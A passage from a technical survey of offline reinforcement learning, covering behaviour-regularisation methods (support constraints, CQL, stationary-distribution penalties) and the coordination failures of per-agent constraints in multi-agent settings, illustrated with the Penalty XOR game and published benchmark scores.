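Unlike KL, squared error can pull the policy towards an action that nobody took, because its average over the records of a state is smallest at the mean recorded action. If half the recorded drivers steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the imitation term pulls the policy towards driving straight ahead.

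### Limiting only the support

A KL penalty favours actions that are common in the data. By the closed form, an action with a recorded probability of 1% becomes more likely than one with 99% only if its value is higher by more than $\alpha \log 99$, or about $4.6\alpha$. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a good action should not be penalised for being rare if the data contain it often enough to estimate its value.

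A small grid task demonstrates the problem. The agent can move right or down and must follow one zigzag path to the goal, where it earns a reward of 1. Leaving the path ends the attempt. The behaviour policy takes the correct move less and less often as it nears the goal. BRAC's learned policy declined in the same way, although the dataset had a million steps. SPOT, a method that penalises actions with low density in the dataset, did well at first but broke down where the wrong move was much more common in the data.

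Gao and colleagues replace the graded penalty with a fixed one that applies only to actions whose density in the data is below a threshold $\epsilon$. Within the support, the policy is free to maximise $Q$. But a small error in the estimated density near the threshold can switch the whole penalty on or off, so the method needs a better model of the data, for which they use a diffusion model, which generates samples by gradually removing noise. On the medium-quality Hopper dataset, their method scored 100.9, against 86.0 for SPOT and 59.3 for TD3+BC. On HalfCheetah data that included expert behaviour, it scored 89.4, slightly below TD3+BC's 90.7.

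Wu and colleagues had found no clear benefit from support-based divergences in their experiments. They suggested that noise in those datasets varied the states more than the actions within a given state, and expected the distinction to matter more in small state spaces. The grid has a small state space.

### Limiting where the policy goes

All of these constraints compare actions one state at a time. Suppose that in each of ten successive states the learned policy always takes an action that the behaviour policy takes one time in ten. The KL divergence is only 2.3 in each state. But the learned policy always reaches the end of this sequence, and the behaviour policy reaches it once in ten billion attempts, so the dataset will almost certainly contain no examples of what happens there.

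The stationary distribution captures this drift. It gives the share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair, with later steps counting for less:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s \mid \pi)\; \pi(a \mid s)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares sum to 1. A policy's expected total reward is the average reward under $d^{\pi}$ divided by $1-\gamma$, so a learner can maximise $\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}[r] - \alpha D(d^{\pi} \| d^{\mu})$ directly. This penalty applies to the states a policy visits as well as its actions.

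*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Soft Behavior Regularization* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2021) uses a known lemma to explain why the penalty should vary by state. The gain of the learned policy $\pi$ over the behaviour policy $\mu$ is the average advantage of $\pi$'s actions, measured with $\mu$'s value function, over the states that $\pi$ visits. Offline methods usually average over the recorded states instead, which is accurate only while both policies visit similar states. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate the ratio of the two state distributions and use it to set the penalty in each state. Their formula relaxes the penalty in states that $\pi$ visits much more often than $\mu$ did. They describe these as states of high confidence, but the data may be thinnest there.

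### Lowering values instead of restricting the policy

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the policy unconstrained and changes policy evaluation. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the usual training error that lowers the values of actions the policy favours and raises those of recorded actions:

$$\min_{Q}\; c\left( \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}[Q(s,a)] \right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[ (Q(s,a) - \text{target})^2 \right]$$

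If the learner stores values in a table, each update sets the value of a recorded action to its target minus $c\,(\pi(a \mid s)/\mu(a \mid s) - 1)$. For the robot that stayed in 60% of its records and went in 40%, if the current policy always goes, the update sets the value of going $1.5c$ below its target and the value of staying $c$ above its target. An unrecorded action has no target, so its value keeps falling for as long as the policy favours it. Levine and colleagues describe the recorded actions as "anchored" by the ordinary training error.

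*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the reduction, averaged over the policy's actions, is $c$ times the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence between $\pi$ and $\mu$. The method therefore still penalises divergence from the data, but it does so through the value function and needs no separate model of $\mu$. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough $c$ the estimated value of the policy is a lower bound on its true value. The required $c$ shrinks as the dataset grows. The bound does not hold for every action, as the raised value of staying shows.

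The approach can also be too cautious. In the 2021 paper's tests on mixtures of random and expert data, CQL performed worse as the share of random data rose.

### What the penalty costs

Suppose an action is a single number $a$ with true value $Q = -a^2$, so the best action is 0. The recorded actions follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1. Multiplying that distribution by $\exp(-a^2/\alpha)$ and normalising gives another normal distribution, with mean $2/(1+2/\alpha)$ and variance $1/(1+2/\alpha)$.

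| $\alpha$ | Centre of the learned policy | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| 1 | 0.67 | −0.78 |
| 10 | 1.67 | −3.61 |
| Pure imitation | 2.00 | −5.00 |

The value function is exact in this example, so the penalty has no errors to correct and only makes the policy worse. TD3+BC with its default setting would choose 1.33. A support limit with a threshold of 0.05 would allow the best action, 0, where the density of recorded actions is 0.054, but a threshold of 0.1 would stop the policy at 0.34.

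*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that such a gap is general. The slope of $Q$ is zero at the best action, but the imitation term still pulls towards a worse recorded action, so training cannot settle at the best action for any finite weight on $Q$. Similar proofs cover KL penalties and weighted imitation, both of which leave some probability on inferior recorded actions. The theorem does not quantify the gap, which can be small. With a squared-error imitation term, the gap can vanish if the recorded actions are scattered evenly around the best one.

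The same paper tests the result on a two-dimensional version of the example, with 10,000 recorded actions centred on (2, 2) and the best action at (0, 0). Squared error, KL and weighted imitation all stopped between the two points, with weighted imitation coming closest to the best action.

The paper's remedy is to imitate actions from a slowly updated copy of the learned policy in place of some recorded actions. It does this where the copy's actions agree better with the direction in which $Q$ rises, and gives them less weight where their estimated values look unusual. On nine robot datasets, this raised TD3+BC's average score from 75.3 to 87.7. Without the reduced weights, the average was 74.3, and scores dropped most on the datasets that included expert behaviour, where straying from the recorded actions does the most harm.

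## How can every agent follow the data while the team leaves it?

The closed-form solution for a single learner also holds for a team if $a$ stands for the joint action. But agents that act separately each need their own policy. Applying the single-agent method to every agent, keeping each one close to its own recorded behaviour, can fail even in a game with one step and four joint actions.

### Two agents, two actions

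Matsunaga and colleagues call the game Penalty XOR, because the team does well when the two actions differ. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via In-Sample Sequential Policy Optimization*, use the same game. Each agent chooses A or B once, without knowing the other's choice, and the team receives one reward:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
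| Agent 1 plays A | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 1 | −2 |

This is a simplified version of the narrow aisle, where A means waiting and B means going. Suppose the dataset contains (A,A), (A,B) and (B,A) in equal parts. The recorded team never played (B,B), so that joint action is OOD, and a learner cannot find out that it carries a penalty of 2.

Start with behaviour cloning, done separately for each agent. Agent 1 plays A in two records out of three, and so does agent 2. If both copy these frequencies perfectly and then act independently, the probabilities multiply:

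| Joint action | Share of the data | Probability under separate imitation |
|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| (A,B) | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| (B,A) | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| (B,B) | 0 | 1/9 |

The average reward is 2/9 + 2/9 − 2 × 1/9 = 2/9, or about 0.22, whereas the recorded team earned 2/3. Neither agent copied the data incorrectly, and more data of the same kind would not change the result. When Matsunaga and colleagues trained two networks in this way, the four probabilities were 0.45, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.11.

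### Letting each agent improve on its records

If each agent also uses the rewards, both move towards B. Agent 1 played B only in the records of (B,A), which had a reward of 1, so it estimates B's value as 1. It played A in the records of (A,A) and (A,B), which had rewards of 0 and 1, so it estimates A's value as 0.5. Agent 2's records give it the same estimates.

The closed-form solution gives the size of the move. For each agent,

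$$\frac{\pi_i(B)}{\pi_i(A)} = \frac{1/3}{2/3}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1 - 0.5}{\alpha}\right)$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the ratio is 0.82, so each agent plays B 45% of the time and the probability of (B,B) is 0.45², or about 0.20. At $\alpha = 0.25$ it is 0.62. The table compares this with applying the same formula once to the joint action, using the recorded joint frequencies and rewards.

| $\alpha$ | (B,B), each agent separately | Average reward | (B,B), joint action | Average reward |
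|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure imitation | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | −1.92 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the joint version, (B,B) keeps probability zero for every $\alpha$, because the closed form gives zero probability to any unrecorded action. In the separate version, the team does worse as the penalty weakens. If both agents play B with probability $p$, the average reward is $2p - 4p^2$, which falls once $p$ exceeds 1/4. Imitation already has $p = 1/3$ and policy improvement only raises it, so no choice of $\alpha$ gets the team above 2/9.

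The separate version has another limit, unrelated to the penalty. The data look the same from both agents' positions, so agents that learn from their own statistics at the same time end up with the same policy. Two identical, independent policies can earn at most 0.25 in this game, at $p = 1/4$. To earn 1, one agent has to play A and the other B. A policy network shared by both agents would therefore be a handicap here, unless it also received the agent's identity as an input. Matsunaga and colleagues gave every method they tested a separate network for each agent, citing Fu and colleagues (2022), who found this necessary in hard coordination tasks.

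### Two penalties for the same joint action

The per-agent constraint fails because it measures distance from the wrong distribution. For a factorised policy, the individual penalties add up to

$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \mu_i) = \mathrm{KL}\Big(\prod_i \pi_i \,\Big\|\, \prod_i \mu_i\Big)$$

where $\mu_i$ is agent $i$'s own recorded behaviour. The team stays close to the product of the individual behaviours, a distribution that no recorded team followed. In the game, that product is the right-hand column of the imitation table, where (B,B) has a probability of 1/9. The penalties for a team that always plays the same joint action are as follows:

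| The team always plays | Penalty against the product of individual behaviours | Penalty against the true joint behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | ln 9/4 = 0.81 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| (A,B) or (B,A) | ln 9/2 = 1.50 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| (B,B) | ln 9 = 2.20 | infinite |

Under the per-agent constraint, the penalty for the unseen joint action is only 0.69 higher than for the best one. (A,A) has the lowest penalty because A is each agent's more common action, but its reward is zero. The joint constraint gives the three recorded joint actions the same penalty and rules out the fourth.

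Jin and Montana's linear bound does not apply to these data, because whenever one agent plays B, the other plays A. Changing only agent 1's action in a recorded (A,B) produces the unrecorded (B,B).

At $\alpha = 1$, the joint solution plays (A,B) and (B,A) 42% of the time each and never plays (B,B), which no factorised policy can do. If the joint policy is trained first and each agent then copies its own action probabilities from it, the team can play (B,B) again. At $\alpha = 0.25$, each agent plays B just under half the time, so the team plays (B,B) with a probability of about 0.25.

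Matsunaga and colleagues tested two methods, outlined roughly here. MADTKD trains a teacher on joint actions and has individual students learn from it. The other is a simple team version of OptiDICE, which optimises the stationary distribution and then extracts the policy by weighted imitation. On the three-action data, both methods gave each of the four joint actions a probability of 0.25, for an average reward of 0.

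But the agents can avoid (B,B) without coordinating at execution. The deterministic policy "agent 1 plays A, agent 2 plays B" is factorised, lies inside the data and earns 1. The best factorised policy under the joint constraint must also give (B,B) probability zero, so one of the agents must never play B. If that is agent 1, agent 2 chooses between two equally common recorded joint actions, (A,A) with a reward of 0 and (A,B) with a reward of 1, and under the closed form it plays B 73% of the time at $\alpha = 1$ and 98% at $\alpha = 0.25$. If it is agent 2, the solution is the mirror image and just as good. The per-agent method has no way to choose between the two.

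### Why value decomposition picks the unseen action

Methods that learn a value function for the whole team from joint rewards also lead to (B,B) if the function satisfies the IGM condition.

Suppose the function fits the three kinds of record exactly, so that $Q(A,A) = 0$ and $Q(A,B) = Q(B,A) = 1$. Then (A,A) cannot be the best joint action, because the other two score higher. If (A,B) is among the best, so is (B,A), because their values are equal. Both agents must then rate A and B equally. Under IGM this would make (A,A) as good as the other two, but its value is 0. So (B,B) must be the best joint action, with an estimated value greater than 1. Liu and colleagues give a proof along these lines, in which both agents end up with $Q_i(B) > Q_i(A)$.

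With the additive form of value decomposition, one can work out the estimate exactly:

$$Q(B,B) = Q(A,B) + Q(B,A) - Q(A,A) = 1 + 1 - 0 = 2$$

The true value is −2. Any perfect fit to the data produces this error, whereas errors from a network's starting values depend on chance.

Adding (B,B) to the data removes the false estimate, but the two best joint actions are now (A,B) and (B,A), and by the same argument no function satisfying IGM can represent this. Matsunaga and colleagues cite a formal proof by Fu and colleagues for the XOR game. The learned function can therefore only approximate the payoffs. If all four joint actions are equally common, the additive function with the smallest squared error gives (A,A) a value of 1, (A,B) and (B,A) a value of 0, and (B,B) a value of −1. The team then plays (A,A) and earns nothing.

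ICQ, which builds its team value with QMIX, gave results consistent with these calculations. In Matsunaga and colleagues' experiments, it converged to (B,B) on the three-action data and to (A,A) when the data contained all four joint actions. It also converged to (A,A) when the data contained only (A,B) and (B,A), where (A,A) is OOD.

### Published scores on the game

Liu and colleagues ran six methods on three datasets, each an equal mix of the joint actions it contains. Besides imitation, these were:

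- OMAR, in which every agent learns its own conservative value function and treats its partner as part of the environment.
- OMIGA, which combines value decomposition with in-sample learning and regularises each agent locally.
- CFCQL, which also uses value decomposition and applies a conservative penalty agent by agent.
- AlberDICE and InSPO, which update the agents one after another.

The table gives the average reward over five training runs, with the calculated result of perfect separate imitation for comparison.

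| Joint actions in the data | Imitation, calculated | Imitation | OMAR | OMIGA | CFCQL | AlberDICE | InSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A,B), (B,A) | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (A,A), (A,B), (B,A) | 0.222 | 0.23 | −2.00 | 0.21 | −0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All four | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The imitation scores agree with the calculation. On the three-action data the measured 0.23 has a standard deviation of 0.01 across runs, so 0.222 lies within it, and a network that played B 32% of the time instead of 33% would account for the whole difference. (The appendix says that each evaluation lasted 32 games. Chance alone would make averages of 32 games vary by about 0.16, so the reported scores probably rest on many more games or on the learned probabilities.)

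OMAR's −2.00 means that both agents always played B. They choose B because they learn its value from records in which the partner always played A. Matsunaga and colleagues found the same result but explain it by saying that each agent assumes a partner who plays A two-thirds of the time. That explanation works for the version of the game in their introduction, where the reward for (B,B) is 0 and such a partner makes B worth 2/3 and A worth 1/3. It does not quite work here, because the reward for (B,B) is −2. A partner who independently played A two-thirds of the time would make B worth 0, and A would be the better choice.

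When the data contains all four joint actions, an agent's own records put A at 0.5 and B at −0.5. Both agents therefore choose A, which matches OMAR's score of 0.00. No joint action is OOD in this dataset, so the team fails only because its agents don't coordinate. Each agent would do better playing B once its partner always plays A, but it still estimates B's value from the partner's actions in the records. A later section covers this problem of outdated partner actions.

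OMAR's perfect score on the two-action data is harder to explain. In these data, each agent's own records give A and B the same value of 1. If two agents broke this tie at random, they would choose a good pair only half the time, and in all five runs only about 3% of the time. Matsunaga and colleagues also report that OMAR found the optimal policy on these data, so the result does not look like a fluke. Some detail of the training apparently breaks the tie in a useful way, but it cannot be identified from the individual values.

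OMIGA learned a policy close to imitation. On the three-action data, it played the four joint actions with probabilities between 0.15 and 0.36, with (B,B) the least common. When Liu and colleagues relaxed its behaviour constraint, it played (B,B) with probability 1. The $\alpha$ table shows the same pattern. They had tried seven regularisation strengths for OMIGA, from 0.1 to 10, and the resulting score of 0.21 is consistent with the calculated maximum of 2/9 for an agent-by-agent penalty.

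CFCQL did worst overall. Two agents flipping coins would earn 0, and CFCQL scored below that on every dataset. Its results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.71 on the two-action data.

AlberDICE and InSPO found a good pair every time. Liu and colleagues also ran InSPO with both agents updating at once instead of in turn. On the three-action data, the four probabilities were then 0.44, 0.23, 0.21 and 0.12, nearly the same as for separate imitation. This is the cleanest comparison in the two papers because only the order of updates changed.

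### Agreeing on one way to cooperate

Matsunaga and colleagues also included a dataset that contains only (A,B). All the methods they tested learned to play it. Adding an equal number of (B,A) records, which are just as good, lowers the reward of separate imitation from 1 to 0. In general, if a share $f$ of the records are (A,B) and the rest are (B,A), separate imitation earns

$$f^2 + (1-f)^2 - 2f(1-f) = (1-2f)^2$$

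The reward is 0.96 when 1% of the records follow the other convention, and 0.64 when 10% do. So agents trained on a dataset made up entirely of optimal play can still play badly together, and the reward is lowest when the two conventions are equally common.

Barde, Foerster and colleagues (2024), in *A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem*, call this the problem of strategy agreement, in which several joint strategies would work but all the agents have to settle on the same one. Agents that learn online reach agreement by interacting. If one of them happens to play B more often, the other gets more reward by playing A, and the small difference grows into a convention. Offline agents get no such feedback, so if two conventions are equally common in the data, they have no reason to prefer either.

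Datasets that mix conventions are probably common. *Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Score Decomposition* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons. Many cooperative tasks have several good solutions, as when two robots must pick the same apple and either of two will do. Researchers often build datasets by pooling demonstrations from different teams, because expert records are expensive. And in large systems of interchangeable agents, the records may not preserve which agent was which. If a team in the aisle always lets the same robot go first, but the labels "robot 1" and "robot 2" are assigned at random in each record, the team's single convention looks like an even mix of two.

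The problem grows quickly with the size of the team. Qiao and colleagues take $n$ agents and two equally common conventions, "everyone plays 1" and "everyone plays 0". Separate imitation makes each agent choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, which spreads the team over $2^n$ joint actions, only two of which are in the data. The total variation distance, which is the share of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, is $1 - 2^{1-n}$. More generally, with $K$ equally common conventions in which every agent does something different each time, the agents all land on the same convention with probability $K^{1-n}$:

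| Agents | 2 conventions | 4 conventions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 0.006% |

Qiao and colleagues describe their result as a minimal illustration, and the table shows a worst case. Conventions often overlap. In the XOR game, for example, the three recorded joint actions use only two actions per agent, so imitation spreads over four joint actions instead of $3^2 = 9$ and produces a recorded one 8 times out of 9. In a larger task, a few agents may have to coordinate at a given moment while the others can act independently.

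How much this matters therefore depends on the task. Liu and colleagues note that the StarCraft II battles usually used to compare these methods have few competing solutions, and that the agents' individual goals there are nearly identical, which suits the IGM condition. CFCQL did worse than coin-flipping in the matrix game but came close to InSPO in those battles, so a good score there is weak evidence that a method can handle data with several conventions.

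## How strongly should each agent be held to its own recorded behaviour?

A penalty on each agent separately cannot rule out every OOD joint action, as the XOR game shows, but it is the usual design. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), who introduced OMIGA in *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Global-to-Local Value Regularization*, observe that most offline methods for teams apply a single-agent technique to each member. This is attractive because a dataset can easily cover each agent's own actions and the single-agent algorithms need few changes. However, choosing the strength of the constraint is harder for a team than for one learner.

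### Batch-constrained and conservative learning, agent by agent

Wang and colleagues compared OMIGA with multi-agent versions of BCQ and CQL. Both baselines compute the team's value as a weighted sum of individual values and apply their constraint to those individual values. The weights $w_i \ge 0$ depend on all the agents' observations.

In the BCQ version, each agent may choose only actions that it took often enough in similar situations. The threshold is 0.3, which in the usual form of BCQ for discrete actions means that an action's estimated probability must be at least 30% of that of the agent's most common action. In the XOR data with three joint actions, each agent plays B half as often as A, so both agents may choose B and the threshold does not exclude (B,B).

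The CQL version adds a penalty to each agent's value training:

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[ \log \sum_{\tilde a_i} \exp Q_i(o_i, \tilde a_i) \;-\; Q_i(o_i, a_i) \right]$$

Here $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes and $a_i$ is its recorded action. The first term is a smooth version of the highest value over all the agent's actions. It replaces the average over the policy's actions in the single-agent penalty described earlier. *Meta-Offline and Distributional Multi-Agent RL for Risk-Aware Decision-Making* (2025) distinguishes an independent form, in which each agent has its own training error, from a centralised form, in which the agents' values add up to one team value. The centralised form might seem able to detect unrecorded combinations, but with an additive team value it cannot, because the smooth maximum over joint actions splits exactly:

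$$\log \sum_{\boldsymbol{a}} \exp \sum_i Q_i(o_i,a_i) = \sum_i \log \sum_{a_i} \exp Q_i(o_i,a_i)$$

One could instead penalise a single value function over the team's joint actions. *B3C* (Kim and Sycara, 2026) points out that this penalty becomes excessive as the team grows. CQL lowers the value of a recorded action by $c(\pi/\mu - 1)$. If eight independent agents each take an action twice as often as in the data, the joint ratio is $2^8$ and the reduction is $255c$, whereas eight separate penalties add up to $8c$. For this reason, *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning For Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shao, Qu and Chen, 2023) computes the penalty for each agent, and Jin and Montana combine a conservative penalty with partial replacement of the recorded actions. A later section covers both methods.

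Wang and colleagues tested the two baselines on StarCraft battles and on multi-agent MuJoCo, which splits the joints of one simulated robot among several agents. Some of their average returns were:

| Dataset | Average return in the data | BCQ, per agent | CQL, per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert | 2,452 | 78 | 159 |
| Ant, expert | 2,055 | 1,318 | 1,042 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 2,785 | 2,993 | 1,190 |
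| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 656 | −334 | 1,999 |
| StarCraft "corridor", good | 19.9 | 15.2 | 5.2 |

Medium-replay data contain everything that a team recorded while training up to a medium level. On most of these datasets, BCQ and CQL both did worse than the team that produced the data. BCQ scored higher than CQL on 10 of the 12 StarCraft datasets, but the two were nearly even on robots. CQL's penalty weight was 1 throughout, so its low scores may partly reflect a poorly chosen weight.

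### When the policy cannot find the better action

*Plan Better Amid Conservatism* (Pan, Huang and colleagues, 2021) identifies a problem with conservative value estimates that is unrelated to overestimation. In its Spread task, agents have to cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding or heading for the same one. With two agents and medium-replay data, per-agent CQL did much better than per-agent TD3+BC, but CQL's improvement over the behaviour policy shrank sharply as the team grew from one agent to five. The decline disappeared when each agent had its own landmark and its own reward, so it came from the need to coordinate, not from the number of agents itself.

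They trace the decline to policy improvement. A gradient step moves an agent's action uphill on the value function from its current position. If the function has a low peak at −0.5 and a higher one at 0.6, a policy that starts near −0.4 ends up at the low peak. One agent at the wrong peak can make the whole team fail.

More training helped only partly. Raising the policy's learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.01 increased CQL's score on Spread from 152 to 268, but at 0.1 the score fell to 100. At 0.01, the best rate, taking 5 or 20 policy updates per step instead of one barely changed the score, giving 279 and 264.

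OMAR, their remedy, adds a search. For each agent it draws a set of candidate actions from a normal distribution and looks up their estimated values. It then moves the centre of the distribution to the average of the candidates, weighting each by the exponential of its value. With one candidate at each peak, of value 1 and 2, the weights are 27% and 73% and the centre moves to 0.30, well on the way to the higher peak. After a few rounds, OMAR picks the action $\hat a_i$ with the highest value among the candidates and the policy's own action. The policy then maximises

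$$(1-\tau)\, Q_i\big(o_i, \pi_i(o_i)\big) - \tau \big(\pi_i(o_i) - \hat a_i\big)^2$$

where $\tau$, unrelated to the expectile in implicit Q-learning, sets how strongly the search result pulls on the policy. This has the form of TD3+BC, but with the best action found in place of the recorded one. Only the CQL penalty now keeps an agent near its data. If that penalty leaves an unrecorded action overestimated, the search is more likely than a gradient step to find it.

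In cooperative navigation, where three agents cover three landmarks, the scores were as follows. A random team scores 0 and an expert team 100.

| Data | TD3+BC, per agent | CQL, per agent | OMAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.8 | 24.0 | 34.4 |
| Medium-replay | 15.4 | 20.0 | 37.9 |
| Medium | 29.3 | 34.1 | 47.9 |
| Expert | 108.3 | 98.2 | 114.9 |

The type of search also matters. On the random data, drawing candidates without refining the distribution scored only 24.3, no better than plain CQL. Intermediate values of $\tau$ worked best, and the best value was smaller for random and medium-replay data than for medium and expert data. On four StarCraft maps, OMAR improved on CQL by an average of 76.7%.

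Other groups report much worse results for OMAR. In Liu and colleagues' StarCraft comparison, OMAR won an average of 21% of battles over 16 datasets, while plain imitation won 38%. Both methods' scores came from Shao and colleagues. On the Hopper expert data, Wang and colleagues measured an average return of 2.4 for OMAR. They used a penalty weight of 1 for both OMAR and CQL, so the low return could be due to a weak method or an unsuitable weight.

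### Too much imitation, or diverging values

The TD3+BC results above rise steeply with data quality, from 9.8 to 108.3. Kim and Sycara interpret such results as over-regularisation, where the imitation term is so strong that the team can hardly improve on the behaviour it copies. They found that when the term is weakened, training often fails to converge because the value estimates become unstable and can diverge. They expect this problem to be worse in larger teams, where the coverage gap is wider.

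Their policy minimises

$$-\frac{w}{\text{average of } |Q|}\, Q\big(s, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_n\big) + \beta \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\pi_i - a_i)^2$$

where $\pi_i$ stands for the action that agent $i$'s policy chooses. As in TD3+BC, a larger weight $w$, which Kim and Sycara call $\alpha$, means less imitation. They recommend fixing $\beta = 1$ and tuning $w$ first.

To keep the values from diverging, they clip the target in policy evaluation:

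$$r + \gamma \min\Big[ Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big),\; R^* \Big], \qquad R^* = M \times \text{highest episode return in the dataset}$$

Normally $M = 1$. The cap is based on the highest return, not the average, because the learned policy should do better than the average recorded episode. If the value estimates start to grow because they are updated from one another, as in the doubling example earlier, they stop growing at the cap. The cap does not limit the team's actual return.

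The cap is loose for long tasks because the episode return is undiscounted, while $Q$ is discounted. With a reward of 1 per step for 1,000 steps, the cap is 1,000, but at a discount factor of 0.99 no true value exceeds 100. Clipping therefore prevents runaway growth but does not correct moderate overestimates, including those that rank a bad action above a good one. The formula also suits only tasks with mainly positive rewards. If every step gave a reward of −1 and the best episode returned −100, the cap would be −100 even for a state one step from the end, whose true value is −1.

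How much clipping adds depends on the task. The first comparison covers three simulated tasks with point-like agents, each with four qualities of data. Averaging the scores that Kim and Sycara report over these 12 datasets gives:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| TD3+BC per agent, as earlier papers ran it | 48.5 |
| CFCQL | 81.9 |
| TD3+BC per agent, retuned by Kim and Sycara | 89.7 |
| The same with clipping (B3C) | 93.7 |

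Retuning the weight on the imitation penalty accounts for 41 of the 45 points gained. On random data from a task in which three predators chase faster prey, retuning raised the score from 5.7 to 105.0, above expert level. Much of the earlier evidence against imitation penalties in teams was therefore evidence against badly chosen weights. But Kim and Sycara tuned the weight for each task, presumably by testing it in the environment, as Wu and colleagues did.

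Clipping mainly made results more reliable. It raised the average on 11 of the 12 datasets and left the other unchanged, and it often reduced the spread between training runs. On the medium predator data, the standard deviation fell from 35.7 to 11.9.

The effect was larger on MuJoCo, where Kim and Sycara also used FACMAC, an online algorithm that combines the agents' values through a non-linear mixing network.

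| Dataset | Average return in the data | Highest return in the data | FACMAC with imitation | FACMAC with B3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 2,785 | 3,866 | 1,043 | 5,404 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 1,416 | 2,114 | 4,668 | 4,757 |
| Ant, medium-expert | 1,737 | 2,124 | 931 | 2,078 |
| HalfCheetah, partial view, medium | 1,224 | 1,758 | 1,284 | 2,188 |
| HalfCheetah, partial view, expert and medium | 2,486 | 3,863 | 1,106 | 1,103 |

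Kim and Sycara conclude that their method does not collapse on any dataset, but in the last row it earns less than half of what the recorded teams earned. A smaller $M$ improved that result.

In the predator task with 3, 6 and 9 agents, the targets diverged faster in larger teams with imitation alone. The average score did not fall (71, 75 and 86), but its standard deviation rose from 3.6 to 20.1 and then 47.8. With clipping, the average scores were 97, 91 and 105, and the standard deviation never exceeded 17.

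Two further tests used the six partial-view HalfCheetah datasets. In the first, imitation alone generally got worse once $w$ exceeded 1. With clipping, $w = 4$ was as good or better in most cases, and performance dropped at 8, though less than without clipping. The second test set $M$ to 0.1, 0.25, 1 and 4. The value 1 was best on five of the six datasets, and every setting beat both no clipping and OMIGA. Even a tenth of the cap was usable, probably because the cap is loose.

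*A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and Zhang, 2026) stabilises the values by rescaling them instead. On expert data from a two-agent Ant, values stayed bounded with separate or additive value functions but grew exponentially with a non-linear mixing network, which can amplify the agents' errors as it combines them. If it amplifies them by 5% and the discount factor is 0.99, each round of bootstrapping multiplies the errors by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04. The paper subtracts the batch average of the values from both the estimate and the target, then divides both by the values' average deviation. This makes updates smaller as the values spread out but does not change the solution that training aims for, whereas clipping changes the target whenever it reaches the cap.

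In 16,384 training runs, Lee and colleagues found that an imitation penalty sometimes did well on expert data but often failed abruptly. Advantage-weighted imitation, which only reweights recorded actions, was more stable. They attribute the penalty's failures to policies that concentrate on high-value actions and so produce out-of-distribution joint actions. They acknowledge that their benchmarks couple the agents only weakly. If the data mix several conventions, agents trained separately with weighted imitation would still be prone to the coordination failure in the XOR game.

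### How results change with α

InSPO updates the agents one after another. Liu and colleagues varied its $\alpha$ on the StarCraft map 6h_vs_8z, where six units face eight. The table gives the share of battles won. The mixed data are half medium and half expert.

| Data | Plain imitation | α = 0.1 | α = 5 | α = 10 | α = 50 | α tuned automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
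| Mixed | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the team did worse than plain imitation on both datasets. On the mixed data, the best and worst fixed settings differed by 0.37, while the tuned version beat CFCQL, the strongest rival there, by only 0.11. A poor choice of $\alpha$ therefore reduced performance more than using CFCQL instead of the tuned version did. The advantage of automatic tuning is less certain, since on expert data it was 0.05 better than $\alpha = 10$, with a standard deviation of 0.11 over five training runs.

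Automatic tuning sets a target for the KL divergence from the behaviour policy. The idea is to raise $\alpha$ when the policy is further from the data than the target and lower it when the policy is closer. (Liu and colleagues print the rule as minimising $\alpha(\mathrm{KL} - \text{target})$ over $\alpha$, which would do the opposite. This is presumably a slip in the sign.)

A target is easier to carry over between tasks than $\alpha$, because $\alpha$ has the units of reward. If every reward doubles, $\alpha$ must also double to give the same policy. However, someone still has to choose the target. In the XOR game, a team that always plays (A,B) has a total per-agent divergence of 1.50, so a target much below that would keep the team from settling on this solution.

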